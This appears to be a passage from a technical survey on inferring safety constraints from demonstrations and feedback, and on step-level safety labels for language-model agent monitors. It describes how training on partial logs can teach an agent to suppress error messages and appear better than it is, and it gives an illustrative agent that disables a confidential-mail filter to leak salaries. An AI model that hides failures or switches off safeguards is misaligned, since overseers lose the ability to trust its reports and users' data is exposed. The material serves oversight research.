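The result works like an "unsafe" label on part of an episode, showing that at least one step is forbidden but not which one. The algorithm, CF-KKT, learns a model of the environment from the demonstrations, makes small random changes to the expert's actions and keeps the simulated episodes that earn more reward. It then raises the average estimated cost of the steps in each of these episodes, which can also raise the estimated cost of harmless steps.

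In four simulated mazes, the unsafe region that CF-KKT inferred overlapped the true one by 0.71 on average, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. An earlier method, ICSDICE, scored 0.43, although it also had data from policies that might have broken the constraint. In five robot tasks, agents trained with CF-KKT's constraints had 35% to 97% fewer violations than agents trained with ICSDICE's. On one task, a four-legged robot still broke the constraint on about 15 of every 1,000 steps, compared with 82 under ICSDICE.

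### A ban or a penalty

A demonstration can show that the expert avoided an action without showing how much reward would have persuaded the expert to take it. Suppose the office agent could save 5 minutes by skipping confirmation, but the employee always asks. Either a ban on skipping or a penalty worth 6 minutes would explain this. If the user is in a long meeting and skipping would save 20 minutes, the penalty would no longer be enough to make the agent ask, but the ban would still require it.

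| Rule | Shortcut worth 5 | Shortcut worth 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Agent asks | Agent asks |
| Penalty of 6 | Agent asks, since 5 − 6 = −1 | Agent skips, since 20 − 6 = 14 |
| Penalty of 25 | Agent asks, since 5 − 25 = −20 | Agent asks, since 20 − 25 = −5 |

Liu and colleagues make the same point with an example in which an agent can take two routes to a goal. Banning the shorter route keeps the agent off it whatever the rewards are, but a penalty for taking it may stop working when the rewards change.

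If the employee turns down the 20-minute saving, the demonstration rules out every penalty below 20, and if the employee accepts it, the demonstration rules out the ban. If the employee never accepts a saving, the demonstrations support the ban only up to the largest saving refused, so developers need to compare that saving with the ones the agent will be offered in use.

Boltzmann errors would also help distinguish a penalty from a ban here. With $\beta = 1$ and a penalty of 6, the employee would skip confirmation about 27% of the time when the shortcut is worth 5, so ten demonstrations without a skip would be strong evidence against that penalty. With a penalty of 15, skips would be so rare that a realistic number of demonstrations could not distinguish the penalty from a ban.

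The same confusion arises when the rule is a limit on an average. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study experts whose objective includes a strictly convex term, such as a bonus for randomness, which makes the best policy unique. They prove that under this condition the best policy within the limits is also the best policy without limits for the modified reward

$$r(s,a) - \sum_i \xi_i\, c_i(s,a).$$

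Each number $\xi_i \ge 0$ is the penalty per unit of the cost $c_i$. These penalties depend on the reward, the limits and the environment, so a penalty that works for one task may be wrong for another.

One example has a single state and two options, slow and fast. Slow earns 0 and fast earns 2, but the agent may choose fast at most 75% of the time. The agent also gets a bonus for randomness and would choose fast 88% of the time without the limit, so the limit holds it at 75%. Someone who didn't know about the limit would infer that fast earns only 1.10 more than slow, as if it carried a penalty of 0.90. If the reward for fast later rises to 4, an agent with the limit still chooses it 75% of the time, while one with the penalty chooses it 96% of the time.

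Knowing the limit creates a different ambiguity, this time about the reward. Any difference in reward of at least 1.10 would push the agent up to the limit, so it would behave the same whether the true difference was 2 or 20. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that when the expert's cost reaches a limit, behaviour generally no longer identifies the reward, even up to potential shaping. The expert's behaviour would then remain optimal if any nonnegative multiple of the limited cost were added to the reward.

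Transferring a reward to new dynamics and cost limits requires identifying it up to a constant. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that developers can do this by restricting the candidate rewards in advance. The restriction works if no two candidates differ only by some combination of potential shaping and the known costs.

The experiment used a 36-cell grid where moves go astray 10% of the time. The agent could spend at most 2% of its time in each of two restricted zones. One class of candidate rewards satisfied the condition and allowed reward only in the 20 edge cells, while the other allowed reward anywhere. The algorithms had the expert's exact behaviour, so a shortage of data cannot explain the errors below.

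| Learner | Shortfall under the original limits | Shortfall with the limits lifted |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the limits, reward on the edge | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |
| Knows the limits, reward anywhere | Practically 0 | 0.0017 |
| Ignores the limits, reward on the edge | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Ignores the limits, reward anywhere | 0.010 | 0.59 |

The last learner is the most worrying because its flexible reward absorbed most of the effect of the limits, so it looked nearly right in the original setting but did worst in the new one. Here the limits were known and only the reward was unknown, which is the reverse of ICRL. In both cases, a mistake about either the limits or the reward distorts what developers infer about the other.

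### CoCoRL works without known rewards

Developers often don't know exactly what a demonstrator was trying to achieve. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* that inferring an ordinary reward instead of constraints can be unsafe. The slow and fast options show why, this time without the bonus for randomness. The best policy chooses fast 75% of the time. An ordinary reward can make this policy optimal only if both options earn the same, but then always choosing fast is also optimal.

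Even when the rewards are known, a single penalty shared between tasks can fail to make the 75% policy optimal in all of them. If choosing fast earns 2 in one task and 4 in another, the penalty must equal 2 in the first and 4 in the second for that policy to be optimal in both.

Lindner and colleagues' algorithm, CoCoRL, avoids inferring rewards altogether. Let $f(\pi)$ list a policy's average totals for some measurable features, such as outside mails and deleted files per episode. CoCoRL assumes that every cost is a weighted sum of these features, so the rule for cost $j$ has the form $\phi_j \cdot f(\pi) \le \xi_j$, where $\xi_j$ is now the limit. Developers know neither the weights $\phi_j$ nor the limits. If the demonstrated policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_k$ are all safe, then any mixture with nonnegative weights $\lambda_i$ that add up to 1 satisfies

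$$\phi_j \cdot \sum_i \lambda_i f(\pi_i) = \sum_i \lambda_i\,\phi_j\cdot f(\pi_i) \le \xi_j.$$

Any policy whose feature averages equal such a mixture is therefore safe. These averages fill the convex hull of the demonstrations, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. The demonstrators can have different goals and pursue them badly, as long as they act safely.

Suppose one employee averages 8 external emails and no deletions, a second averages no external emails and 4 deletions, and a third does neither. An agent that averages 4 external emails and 2 deletions is provably safe, but one that averages 8 and 4 can't be proven safe from these demonstrations. It would be safe if the limits were 10 emails and 5 deletions, but unsafe if emails plus twice the deletions must not exceed 8, and both rules are consistent with all three employees' behavior.

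Lindner and colleagues prove that this caution is unavoidable, because for every policy outside the hull, some set of constraints allows all the demonstrations but forbids that policy. Without the third employee, even an agent that sends and deletes nothing would be outside the hull, because the rule might require some activity. CoCoRL can therefore refuse harmless behaviour, whereas the smallest set of bans can permit harmful behaviour.

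The guarantee applies only to averages, so a policy in the hull can still exceed a limit in individual episodes. However, the guarantee does cover total bans. If deleting a backup is one of the features and no employee ever does it, no policy in the hull does it either.

With suitable features, the hull can exclude policies that leak a secret. Suppose the features count each combination of secret and answer, and each demonstrator either always answers x or always answers y. In every mixture of their averages, each answer is as frequent under one secret as under the other. The hull therefore excludes the two policies whose answer reveals the secret, which verdicts on single runs could not do.

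In 10-by-10 grid worlds with limits on visits to certain cells, CoCoRL consistently found safe policies in 100 random trials. It stayed safe when the goals changed and when the chance of a random move fell from 20% to zero. None of the methods that inferred rewards was reliably safe. Reusing the best demonstrated policy worked as well as CoCoRL in the original environment but became unsafe when the dynamics changed.

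Lindner and colleagues also used a driving simulator with a four-way intersection. In one test, CoCoRL learned from left and right turns and then had to drive straight. In another, it met drivers who were more aggressive than those in the demonstrations. It stayed safe in both and earned high returns with about 200 demonstrations. With fewer, the search sometimes found no policy inside the hull, and the car waited at the intersection. The methods that inferred rewards usually avoided crashes but ignored speed limits and safe distances.

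The theory requires far more demonstrations than these experiments used. If the demonstrators are optimal and their tasks resemble those in use, the number required depends on how many corners the true safe region has. With 10 limits and 10 features, the region can have around 100,000 corners, and the bound for a 95% chance of finding the best safe policy is about 29 million demonstrators.

CoCoRL also needs each demonstrator's averages, which developers must estimate from episodes. For 10 features, 5 limits, 200 demonstrators and a discount factor of 0.9, about 50,000 episodes from each demonstrator are enough, by the bound, to keep the excess cost below 1% of the largest possible total with 95% confidence, though fewer demonstrators or episodes might also be enough. A more basic weakness is that one unsafe demonstrator can extend the hull beyond the true limits, and the method has no way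 to detect this.

### Several tasks, one constraint

Demonstrations of different tasks narrow the ambiguity because the incentive to break a given rule varies by task. An employee who must free disk space has a reason to delete backups, so leaving them alone reveals the ban, whereas an employee who answers customers has no reason to delete them anyway. Other tasks involve unfamiliar but harmless steps, which the algorithm then has to permit.

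*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) introduced the problem of learning a constraint shared across tasks. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) presented a method that works with neural networks. It repeatedly trains one agent per task to maximise reward under a common constraint, then changes the constraint to penalise the agents' behaviour more than the experts'. The rewards must be known, but the weight on the constraint can differ between tasks, which avoids the problem with a single shared penalty.

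One experiment used a maze where a simulated robot could walk through walls but incurred a penalty for doing so. From demonstrations of one task, the constraint-learning algorithm inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning a separate constraint from each task and combining all ten didn't help either. Learning one constraint from all ten tasks together recovered most of the maze, and the agents matched the experts' performance and safety.

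Full identification would take many more tasks. Kim and colleagues say that one suitable expert policy for each state-action pair is enough to identify the constraint up to scale, if every expert reaches the limit and none is a mixture of the others. For 1,000 states and four actions, that is 4,000 policies. Policies from one environment can never rule out potential shaping, however, so only about 3,000 of them would add information.

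Kim and colleagues consider full identification an unnecessarily strong goal. They prove that a learned constraint can keep agents about as safe as the experts on average if new tasks come from the same source as the demonstrated ones. The number of tasks needed grows with the square of the episode length and only logarithmically with the number of candidate constraints. Agents that are safe on average can still fail seriously on a rare task, such as the only one in a thousand that rewards deleting backups.

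Kim and colleagues also criticise CoCoRL for confining the agent to mixtures of what the experts did, which may perform badly on a new task. Lindner and colleagues prove that, without further information, nothing outside the hull is certain to be safe. Kim and colleagues have that information because they know the rewards. The right method for the office agent therefore depends on how well developers know what the employees were trying to achieve.

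*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) sorts demonstrations from different kinds of expert into groups, then learns separate reward weights for each group and constraints shared by all groups. This removes the need to know every reward in advance but brings back the risk of mistaking a preference that everyone shares for a prohibition. For example, if every employee avoids the same clumsy web form, the demonstrations alone cannot show whether the form is forbidden.

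## What the labeller sees and means

Most of the results so far assume that people see everything relevant in an episode and judge it by the rule the learning algorithm is designed for. Real reviewers may miss a failure that isn't in the log, apply a different rule, or prefer an episode partly because it was useful. Labelling smaller units solves some of these problems, but reviewers often need to see more or answer a different question.

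### When the log hides a failure

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study people who compare episodes from incomplete observations. A person sees observations $o$, forms a belief $B(\tau \mid o)$ about which episode $\tau$ produced them, and compares the returns they expect, with Boltzmann noise. Suppose that each episode always produces the same observations $o(\tau)$, and that developers train the agent as if people saw everything. Training then maximises how good an episode looks,

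$$G_{obs}(\tau) = \sum_{\tau'} B(\tau' \mid o(\tau))\, G(\tau'),$$

instead of its true return $G(\tau)$.

In the paper's main example, an agent installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, a package for computing on the graphics card. Success is worth 10 and failure −5. The agent can also suppress error messages, and a hidden failure is worth −6 because people dislike concealment. (The paper leaves some of these numbers open; these come from its first experiment.) The installation works half the time, and the log always shows a success.

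If the log shows only the driver, the person thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped there, for a total of 1, or hid a failure, for a total of −5. The person therefore values the log at −2, the average of the two. If the agent fails openly, the person correctly values the log at −4.

| Policy | True average | Average as judged |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA and show errors | 0.5(11) + 0.5(−4) = 3.5 | 3.5 |
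| Install CUDA and hide errors | 0.5(11) + 0.5(−5) = 3.0 | 0.5(11) + 0.5(−2) = 4.5 |

Training selects the policy that hides errors unless the labeller is more than 5/6 sure that a short log conceals a failure.

Strong suspicion causes a different problem. If CUDA installs only 10% of the time, the best policy is to stop after the driver, because an open attempt is worth −2.5 on average. But a labeller who is 90% sure that a short log hides a failure values such a log at −4.4. The trained agent will therefore attempt an installation that will probably fail, because stopping early would look suspicious.

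Lang and colleagues prove that if the policy that looks best is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not look best, the best-looking policy must have at least one of two faults. One is deceptive inflation, where the agent looks better by making people overestimate it more. The other is overjustification, where the agent gives up true reward so that people underestimate it less.

Developers who know what people believe can correct for some of this, but not always for all of it. In the example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent hid errors. If people think both equally likely, their comparisons determine only the average value of the two kinds of success, which is 10. A return function that gives 20 when the agent succeeds and hides errors, and 0 when it succeeds without hiding them, would lead to the same comparisons. Under that function, hiding errors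 earns 8 on average and showing them earns −1.5, so an agent could learn to hide errors even if developers model people's beliefs correctly.

Lang and colleagues prove that, in general, labels cannot distinguish two return functions if and only if their difference, apart from a constant, averages to zero under the person's belief for every observation. They tested the correction in four small simulated cases where ordinary training never found the best policy. The correction found it in three, though they attribute one of these successes to luck because the labels still left the return ambiguous. It failed in the case shown in the table.

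Step labels based on the same log would not help, because the log is identical whether the agent hid a failure or stopped. Testing afterwards whether CUDA works would not distinguish these cases, since CUDA is missing in both. Reviewers need to see the agent's commands, including the one that suppresses errors, and a judgement on the whole episode is then enough.

A policy-level audit can also help. If auditors with full access find that this agent always hides its failures and never stops early, reviewers should value every short log at −5. They would then value the policy that hides errors at 3.0, which is its true value. The auditors would have to repeat the audit as training changes the agent.

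### Beliefs about features

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a person's belief about an episode as a list of features, such as how secure or simple a piece of code is, because nobody forms a probability distribution over thousands of possible episodes. Let $\lambda(\tau)$ list the true features of episode $\tau$, $\epsilon(o)$ the features the person believes are present after observing $o$, and $w$ the value the person places on each feature. The true return is $\lambda(\tau)\cdot w$, but the person's rating is $\epsilon(o)\cdot w$.

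A learner that knows $\lambda$ and $\epsilon$ can try to solve for $w$. The ratings determine every return if the true features of each possible episode are a weighted sum of feature lists that the person believed they saw:

$$\lambda(\tau) = \sum_o z_{\tau,o}\,\epsilon(o) \quad\text{for some numbers } z_{\tau,o}.$$

If developers know nothing about $w$ in advance, this condition is also necessary. Prior knowledge can replace some of the ratings. For instance, if developers know that two features have exactly opposite values, they need to learn only one of those values.

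In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a reviewer rating code misses a security flaw in a valid program. If the reviewer notices no flaw in any other program either, the ratings contain no information about security, and a return function that rewards flaws fits them perfectly. Adding one program whose flaw the reviewer notices solves the problem.

Suppose the reviewer gives 4 to the program with the missed flaw and −6 to an otherwise identical program with an obvious one. A learner given a record of what the reviewer noticed can infer that validity is worth 4 and a flaw −10. It can then correct the first rating to −6.

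Labelling smaller units helps here if it makes harm easier to recognise. A reviewer who overlooks a leak in a long log may notice it when shown only the email that contains it, and that label can provide the missing feature.

It is hard to know what reviewers noticed. Lang and colleagues prove that when no ambiguity remains, a small enough error in the beliefs attributed to reviewers causes only a small error in the inferred returns. Lang and Forré show that developers can also use a richer model of reviewers' beliefs, provided it leaves no ambiguity and can represent every combination of returns and ratings that the true model allows. They suggest building it from the internal representations of a large pretrained model, but their paper is theoretical and does not test this.

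### Summed reward or regret

Even reviewers who see everything may not judge as the algorithm expects. Most methods assume that people compare fragments of behaviour by their summed reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge by regret, or how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best ones available. If $V^*$ and $Q^*$ are the value and Q-value under the best policy, measured in reward, the regret of a fragment $\sigma$ is

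$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

This is the advantage reading of a step label, but with the best policy as the baseline instead of the agent's current one.

Knox and colleagues compare a car that is speeding towards a wall but has not yet hit it with one that avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first has the higher summed reward so far, but also the higher regret. Luck also affects summed reward and regret differently. If the office agent emails a payroll file to a mistyped address and the email bounces, the summed harm may be zero, but the decision was as bad as if a stranger had received the file.

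Knox and colleagues prove that comparisons based on regret always identify the set of optimal policies, whether or not the comparisons are noisy, if people compare every pair of fragments of some fixed length an unlimited number of times. A fragment has zero regret exactly when every action in it is optimal, so the top-ranked fragments contain all the optimal actions.

Judgements by summed reward can fail to identify the optimal policies in three situations:

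- People make no errors. As with error-free comparisons of complete episodes, their answers show how outcomes rank but not how far apart they are, which can decide whether a gamble is worth taking.
- Episodes vary in length. Adding the same amount to the reward of every step changes no comparison between fragments of equal length. But an agent that loses 1 per step will hurry to the goal, while one that gains 1 per step will avoid reaching it.
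- Each fragment is a single step. The comparisons then reveal nothing about the discount factor, which can affect which policy is best.

So cutting episodes into single steps does not remove these ambiguities by itself. Skalse and colleagues propose comparing a step with an empty fragment, which reveals a constant added to every step because the two fragments differ in length.

Regret, like other advantages, is the same under both hypotheses about the payroll file, so regret labels cannot identify which step does the harm, even when they are given for single steps. A monitor that blocks harmful steps therefore needs reviewers to judge the harm that each step itself does.

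To see which standard people use, Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 people who watched a delivery van make short drives on a grid. The participants knew what each event earned or cost in dollars. Regret predicted their choices better than summed reward, with a cross-entropy loss of 0.57 against 0.62 (lower is better, and guessing gives 0.69). Training with the regret model also produced near-optimal policies more often when the data set was small, though both models always produced them with larger sets.

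The participants had practised the task, and the researchers excluded those who understood it poorly, so untrained reviewers may judge differently. The van's moves also involved no chance, so the data don't show how people treat lucky outcomes. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by either standard and that training or the interface can affect which they use. Developers should therefore tell reviewers whether to judge the decision or its result.

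### What people want and how they err

Knox and colleagues could test two standards because they already knew the reward. Developers usually don't know what a person wants or how that person makes mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no one can ever separate the two from behaviour alone.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" describes a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy $\pi = p(R)$. Any reward function is compatible with that policy, because a planner could ignore the reward and always output $\pi$. For example, an employee who always asks for confirmation may value confirmation, or may hate it and reliably choose what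 they like least.

Watching the person in more environments does not solve this, although it can resolve the ambiguity from potential shaping. For any policy an agent adopts, some reward that fits the person's behaviour gives that policy at least half the worst possible regret.

Scientists usually choose among theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a description, and give three absurd explanations that are very short by this measure:

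| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and outputs the observed behaviour | 0 for everything |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the observed action, 0 for any other |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the observed action, 0 for any other |

Each program is only slightly longer than the shortest program that generates the behaviour. No explanation can be much shorter than that, because a planner and reward that explain the behaviour must together generate it. Reversing the correct explanation also adds little length. A planner that does the opposite of what its reward recommends, combined with the opposite reward, produces the same actions.

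Armstrong and Mindermann argue less formally that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones. This is the weakest part of their argument. The absurd explanations are close to the minimum length, but the true one might be at the minimum, if a person's real wants and habits are the shortest way to generate their behaviour. The argument also seems to imply that a preference for simplicity can't help physicists, since a "law" that lists every event in the universe always fits, yet that preference does help them.

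The comparison with physics is weak because physicists can test a law by its predictions, whereas a wrong division into wants and errors predicts behaviour just as well as the right one. A program can predict someone's choices without specifying that one habit is a bias and another a taste, so including that information makes the explanation longer. The reversed explanation is also hard to rule out, because a search for the shortest program might reject it by only a few bits, and a margin that small can depend on the programming language.

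The problem also applies to labels, because giving a label is behaviour. A reviewer who marks a step unsafe may think it is unsafe, or may think it is safe and always press the wrong button. In the Boltzmann model, reversing the sign of $\beta$ and of every reward leaves all choice probabilities unchanged. This ambiguity affects step, trajectory and policy labels, so labelling smaller units does not remove it.

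Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that developers have to add normative assumptions, which no amount of observation can provide. A modest assumption is enough to rule out the reversal. If developers assume that wiping every backup is worse than doing nothing, they can infer the sign of $\beta$ from a few comparisons between the two. Subtler errors, such as a tendency to underrate rare harms, require stronger assumptions.

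### Asking about safety separately

Honest and well-informed reviewers can still mix two aims in one answer. Suppose they prefer the episode with the higher reward $r$ minus $w$ times its cost $c$. For any function $d$ of the steps,

$$(r + w\,d) - w\,(c + d) = r - w\,c,$$

so the learner can add any amount to the cost of a step and make up for it in the reward. Blended preferences therefore cannot show whether a policy stays within a limit on harm. Single-step comparisons have the same problem if they ask only which step was better overall.

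Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, ask about the two aims separately. For each pair of fragments, people say which did the task better and mark each fragment safe or unsafe. The algorithm, PreSa, trains a policy on these answers without first learning rewards or costs. It scores each fragment by how much more likely its actions are under the new policy than under a reference policy that imitates the data:

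$$\psi(\sigma) = b\sum_t \gamma^t \log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{ref}(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

where $b$ is a constant. Safe fragments should score above the average and unsafe ones below it. PreSa converts the distance from the average into a probability of classifying the fragment correctly. It then fits the task preferences, using the regret model, while trying to keep the average of these probabilities above a threshold.

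Like RLSF, PreSa gives every step in a fragment that fragment's label, so harmless steps can be labelled unsafe. Gong and colleagues also prove that the average classification score carries over to new fragments from the same source as the data. This result does not bound the harm the trained policy does, because that policy may produce quite different fragments.

In simulated tasks with computer-generated labels, PreSa met the cost limit on 14 of the 17 tasks in the main comparison. A method that first learned separate reward and cost models from feedback met it on four, though it earned more reward on average. In one drone task, PreSa's costs fell as the labelled fragments became longer, so shorter fragments are not always better.

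Gong and colleagues also collected human labels for two driving tasks. Reviewers later judged 85% of PreSa's episodes safe, compared with 77% for a policy trained on a single overall preference. If each method was tested on about 60 episodes, the gap is about five episodes and could easily be due to chance. PreSa was also trained on three answers per pair rather than one, so the test doesn't show which method is better for the same labelling effort.

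### Inferring a shared rule from a crowd

Existing preference data often lack separate safety labels. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, try to recover safety from blended preferences by using the differences between people. Sales staff may want the office agent to reply quickly and lawyers may want it to be thorough, while both object to leaks. Lin and Brown write the reward of user group $z$ as

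$$r_z(s,a) = r_{user}(s,a,z) + r_{share}(s,a),$$

where $r_{share}$ is $-K$ for an unsafe step and 0 otherwise.

Suppose each trajectory has $L$ steps and each person's own reward for a step is between $-M$ and $M$. If the penalty $K$ for being unsafe exceeds $2LM$, everyone prefers every safe trajectory to every unsafe one. Lin and Brown prove that a single reward model trained on unlimited pooled preferences will then also rank every safe trajectory above every unsafe one. For 50 steps and $M=1$, the penalty must exceed 100. If people instead compare single steps by their rewards, the same reasoning shows that the penalty only needs to exceed 2.

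But the pooled model also learns what the majority wants besides safety. Once one group provides a large enough share of the labels, the model ranks trajectories exactly as that group does. Lin and Brown's formula puts the share that guarantees this between half and nearly all of the labels, depending on how the group ranks the trajectories. Adding such a model to the reward for a new task would push the agent towards the majority's goals.

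Their method combines behaviours instead of rewards. A neural network infers from each set of preferences what kind of user gave it, and the algorithm learns a policy for each kind. For a new task, a higher-level policy chooses which of these policies to follow at every step. If each one is optimal for its users, none takes an unsafe step, so no combination of them does. This holds for a forbidden step but not automatically for a budget. If the state doesn't include a count of outside mails sent, the office agent could send ten under one policy and ten more under another.

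Lin and Brown tested this in six simulated environments. The table shows average task reward relative to a method given the true safety costs, and average violations relative to an agent that ignored safety.

| Source of safety information | Task reward | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Separate preferences about safety alone | 1.04 | 0.01 |
| Pooled reward model, added with equal weight | 0.82 | 0.05 |
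| Combined policies (two versions) | 0.92–0.93 | 0.02–0.03 |

When one group supplied ten times as much data as the others, the combined policies performed only slightly worse, but the method of adding the pooled reward model became clearly worse. Separate safety preferences still gave the best results, so developers who can ask labellers about safety directly should do so.

A computer generated all these preferences from rewards that fit the method's assumptions. When Lin and Brown flipped some labels at random, violations rose. Real crowds may also disagree about safety, and the method can mistake a shared dislike for a safety rule, as can happen with demonstrations. A larger crowd doesn't help when everyone reads the same incomplete log, because they can all approve the same hidden failure.

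## How step and trajectory labels work for language-model agents

People need to know which step counts as unsafe before they can mark it in an agent's log. A leak often takes several actions, and recent datasets for tool-using language-model agents differ in which one they mark.

### Which step counts as unsafe

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) marks the first hazard step, which is the earliest action that crosses a safety boundary on its own. The action must cause a concrete hazard when executed, so one that only looks sensitive doesn't count.

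*StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) marks three points in an unsafe run, which may coincide. The signal is the first action that reveals concrete preparation for the harm. The boundary is the first action that is itself unsafe, for example because it attempts the harm or materially enables it. The last preventable action is the one that does the irreversible harm, and a monitor can still stop it just before it runs.

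Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent MechSuits*, count only actions that directly carry out the harm, not the preparation for it.

Suppose an employee asks the office agent to email colleagues' salaries to a friend outside the company, which company policy forbids. The agent complies in four steps.

| Step | Lin and colleagues | Gu and colleagues | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Copy the salaries into a draft to the friend | Not yet a hazard | Signal | Preparation |
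| 2. Switch off the filter that blocks confidential mail | First hazard | Boundary | Preparation |
| 3. Send the draft | After the first hazard | Last preventable action | Harmful |
| 4. Send a copy to a second outsider | After the first hazard | Too late to prevent the harm | Harmful |

Step 2 is debatable. A reviewer who thinks switching off the filter does no harm by itself would put the first hazard at step 3.

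A monitor learns different things from these labels. From Gu and colleagues' labels, it learns to let the agent continue before the signal, ask for clarification from the signal until the boundary, and stop the agent at any point from the boundary to the last preventable action. Luo and colleagues leave preparation steps out of their detector's training data, so a monitor can't learn from their labels what to do at steps 1 and 2. They also label every step of a harmless task as harmless. If the employee had asked for an ordinary report and the agent had leaked the salaries by mistake, no step would be labelled harmful.

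The boundary and the harmful action are close to the cost meaning of a bad step, because they concern what the action itself does. The signal is closer to the high Q-value meaning, because it concerns what is likely to follow.

The choice of definition also affects whether an early alarm counts as good or bad. On one benchmark, DreamGuard intervened an average of 3.6 steps before the first hazard, which Lin and colleagues count as a success. Gu and colleagues classify an intervention two or more steps before the last preventable action as early and warn that early alarms can stop harmless work.

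### Who gives the labels

Several recent projects train guard models, which judge whether another agent's behaviour is safe. *AgentDoG* (2026) trains them on labels for whole runs and treats a run as unsafe if any step is, the same rule RLSF assumes. Its successor, *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), still judges the entire run. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) provides 1,000 runs for testing such models, with no step labels.

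*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li et al., 2026) trains a guard model that can judge either a whole run or a single proposed action. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) supplies the step labels that DreamGuard learns from. *ToolComp* (Nath, Raja et al., 2025) labels the steps an agent takes to answer questions with tools such as a search engine and a calculator, but the labels cover correctness, not safety.

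In most of these datasets, a program or a model proposes the label and people, if they take part at all, correct it.

| Dataset | Unit | Source of the first label | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentDoG*, training data | Run | A model's plan for the run | Rules and a model discard about half the runs |
| Li and colleagues | Run | A model's plan for the run | Five of the authors review all 1,000 runs |
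| Zheng and colleagues | Step | A plan that fixes the first unsafe action | Rules and a model |
| Gu and colleagues | Step | A model that has read the whole run | A second model that sees only the log so far |
| Lin and colleagues | First hazard step | GPT-5.1, or existing step labels | Two people review the new labels and settle disagreements |
| Luo and colleagues | Step | Keyword rules, then two models | People review all labels |
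| Dhodapkar and Pishori | Step | Fixed rules for 85% of steps, a model for the rest | The authors review a sample |
| Nath and colleagues, test data | Step | People, as the agent produces each step | The authors and three annotators review everything again |

Rules take little effort to apply and are consistent, but they can leave out relevant information. Dhodapkar and Pishori's rules depend on which tool the agent uses and how sensitive its data are, not on what it writes. An email with a harmless summary can therefore count as a leak if the agent has read sensitive files.

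Their labels take history into account. The state records the most sensitive data the agent has seen, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. This state plays the same role as the extra bit in the office agent's confirmation rule. A monitor that used it caught 94.7% of violating runs and flagged 11.8% of safe ones. A language model that judged each action without history caught 52.6% of violating runs and flagged 38.2% of safe ones.

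That comparison favours the monitor, because the state it reads also defines the labels. The type of task also largely predicts whether a run contains a violation. Across all 357 runs, violations occurred in 180 of the 200 runs on communication and data handling, and in 6 of the other 157. Flagging every run of these two types before the agent did anything would catch 97% of violations and flag 12% of safe runs, which is about as good as the monitor.

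### How often people agree

Lin and colleagues had two people review the first hazard step on three benchmarks. The "hazard exists" column gives Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

| Benchmark | Same step | At most one step apart | Hazard exists (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 88.1% | 95.1% | 0.88 |
| Agent Security Bench | 84.9% | 92.3% | 0.86 |
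| ASSE-Security | 79.6% | 89.6% | 0.84 |

GPT-5.1 had already proposed labels, so agreement might be lower if people labelled from scratch. Even small disagreements matter when researchers measure timing, because moving the hazard label by one step can change whether an alarm came before it. On ASSE-Security, DreamGuard intervened before the first hazard in 34.8% of unsafe runs. Reviewers disagreed on about a fifth of the runs, so this figure depends partly on how they settled those disagreements.

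People seem to agree more readily on whether a run is unsafe than on how it went wrong. When Li and colleagues checked all 1,000 runs in ATBench, they changed only five of the safe-or-unsafe labels. But in 129 of the 497 unsafe runs, they changed at least one of the labels for where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm resulted.

In a separate study, three annotators labelled 50 unsafe runs independently. Their answers matched the final labels 84.7% of the time on the source of the risk, 84.7% on the harm and 67.3% on the type of failure.

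The five changed verdicts probably make judging whole runs look easier than it is, because the reviewers were correcting existing labels and the runs came from plans that specified a safe or unsafe outcome. *AgentDoG* reports that four language models, each given the complete log, disagreed about the verdict on 227 of the 500 runs in an earlier version of ATBench.

Two people then reviewed each of those 227 runs, and a third settled disagreements. For the 273 runs on which the models agreed, people checked a random fifth, about 55 runs, and found no mistakes. With a sample of that size, an error rate of up to about 5% is still plausible.

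### Labels given in hindsight

GPT-5.6 Luna had read the whole run when it produced the labels that Gu and colleagues call step-level. It started from the benchmark's verdict that the run was unsafe, then looked for the signal, the boundary and the last preventable action. The reviewers in Lin and colleagues' study also worked with hindsight, using the consequences of an action to find the first hazard.

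Hindsight helps an auditor identify what caused the harm. For example, a reply from a stranger may show that an earlier email went to the wrong address. But a monitor has to decide before the reply arrives, so a label based on the reply may require information the monitor could not have had.

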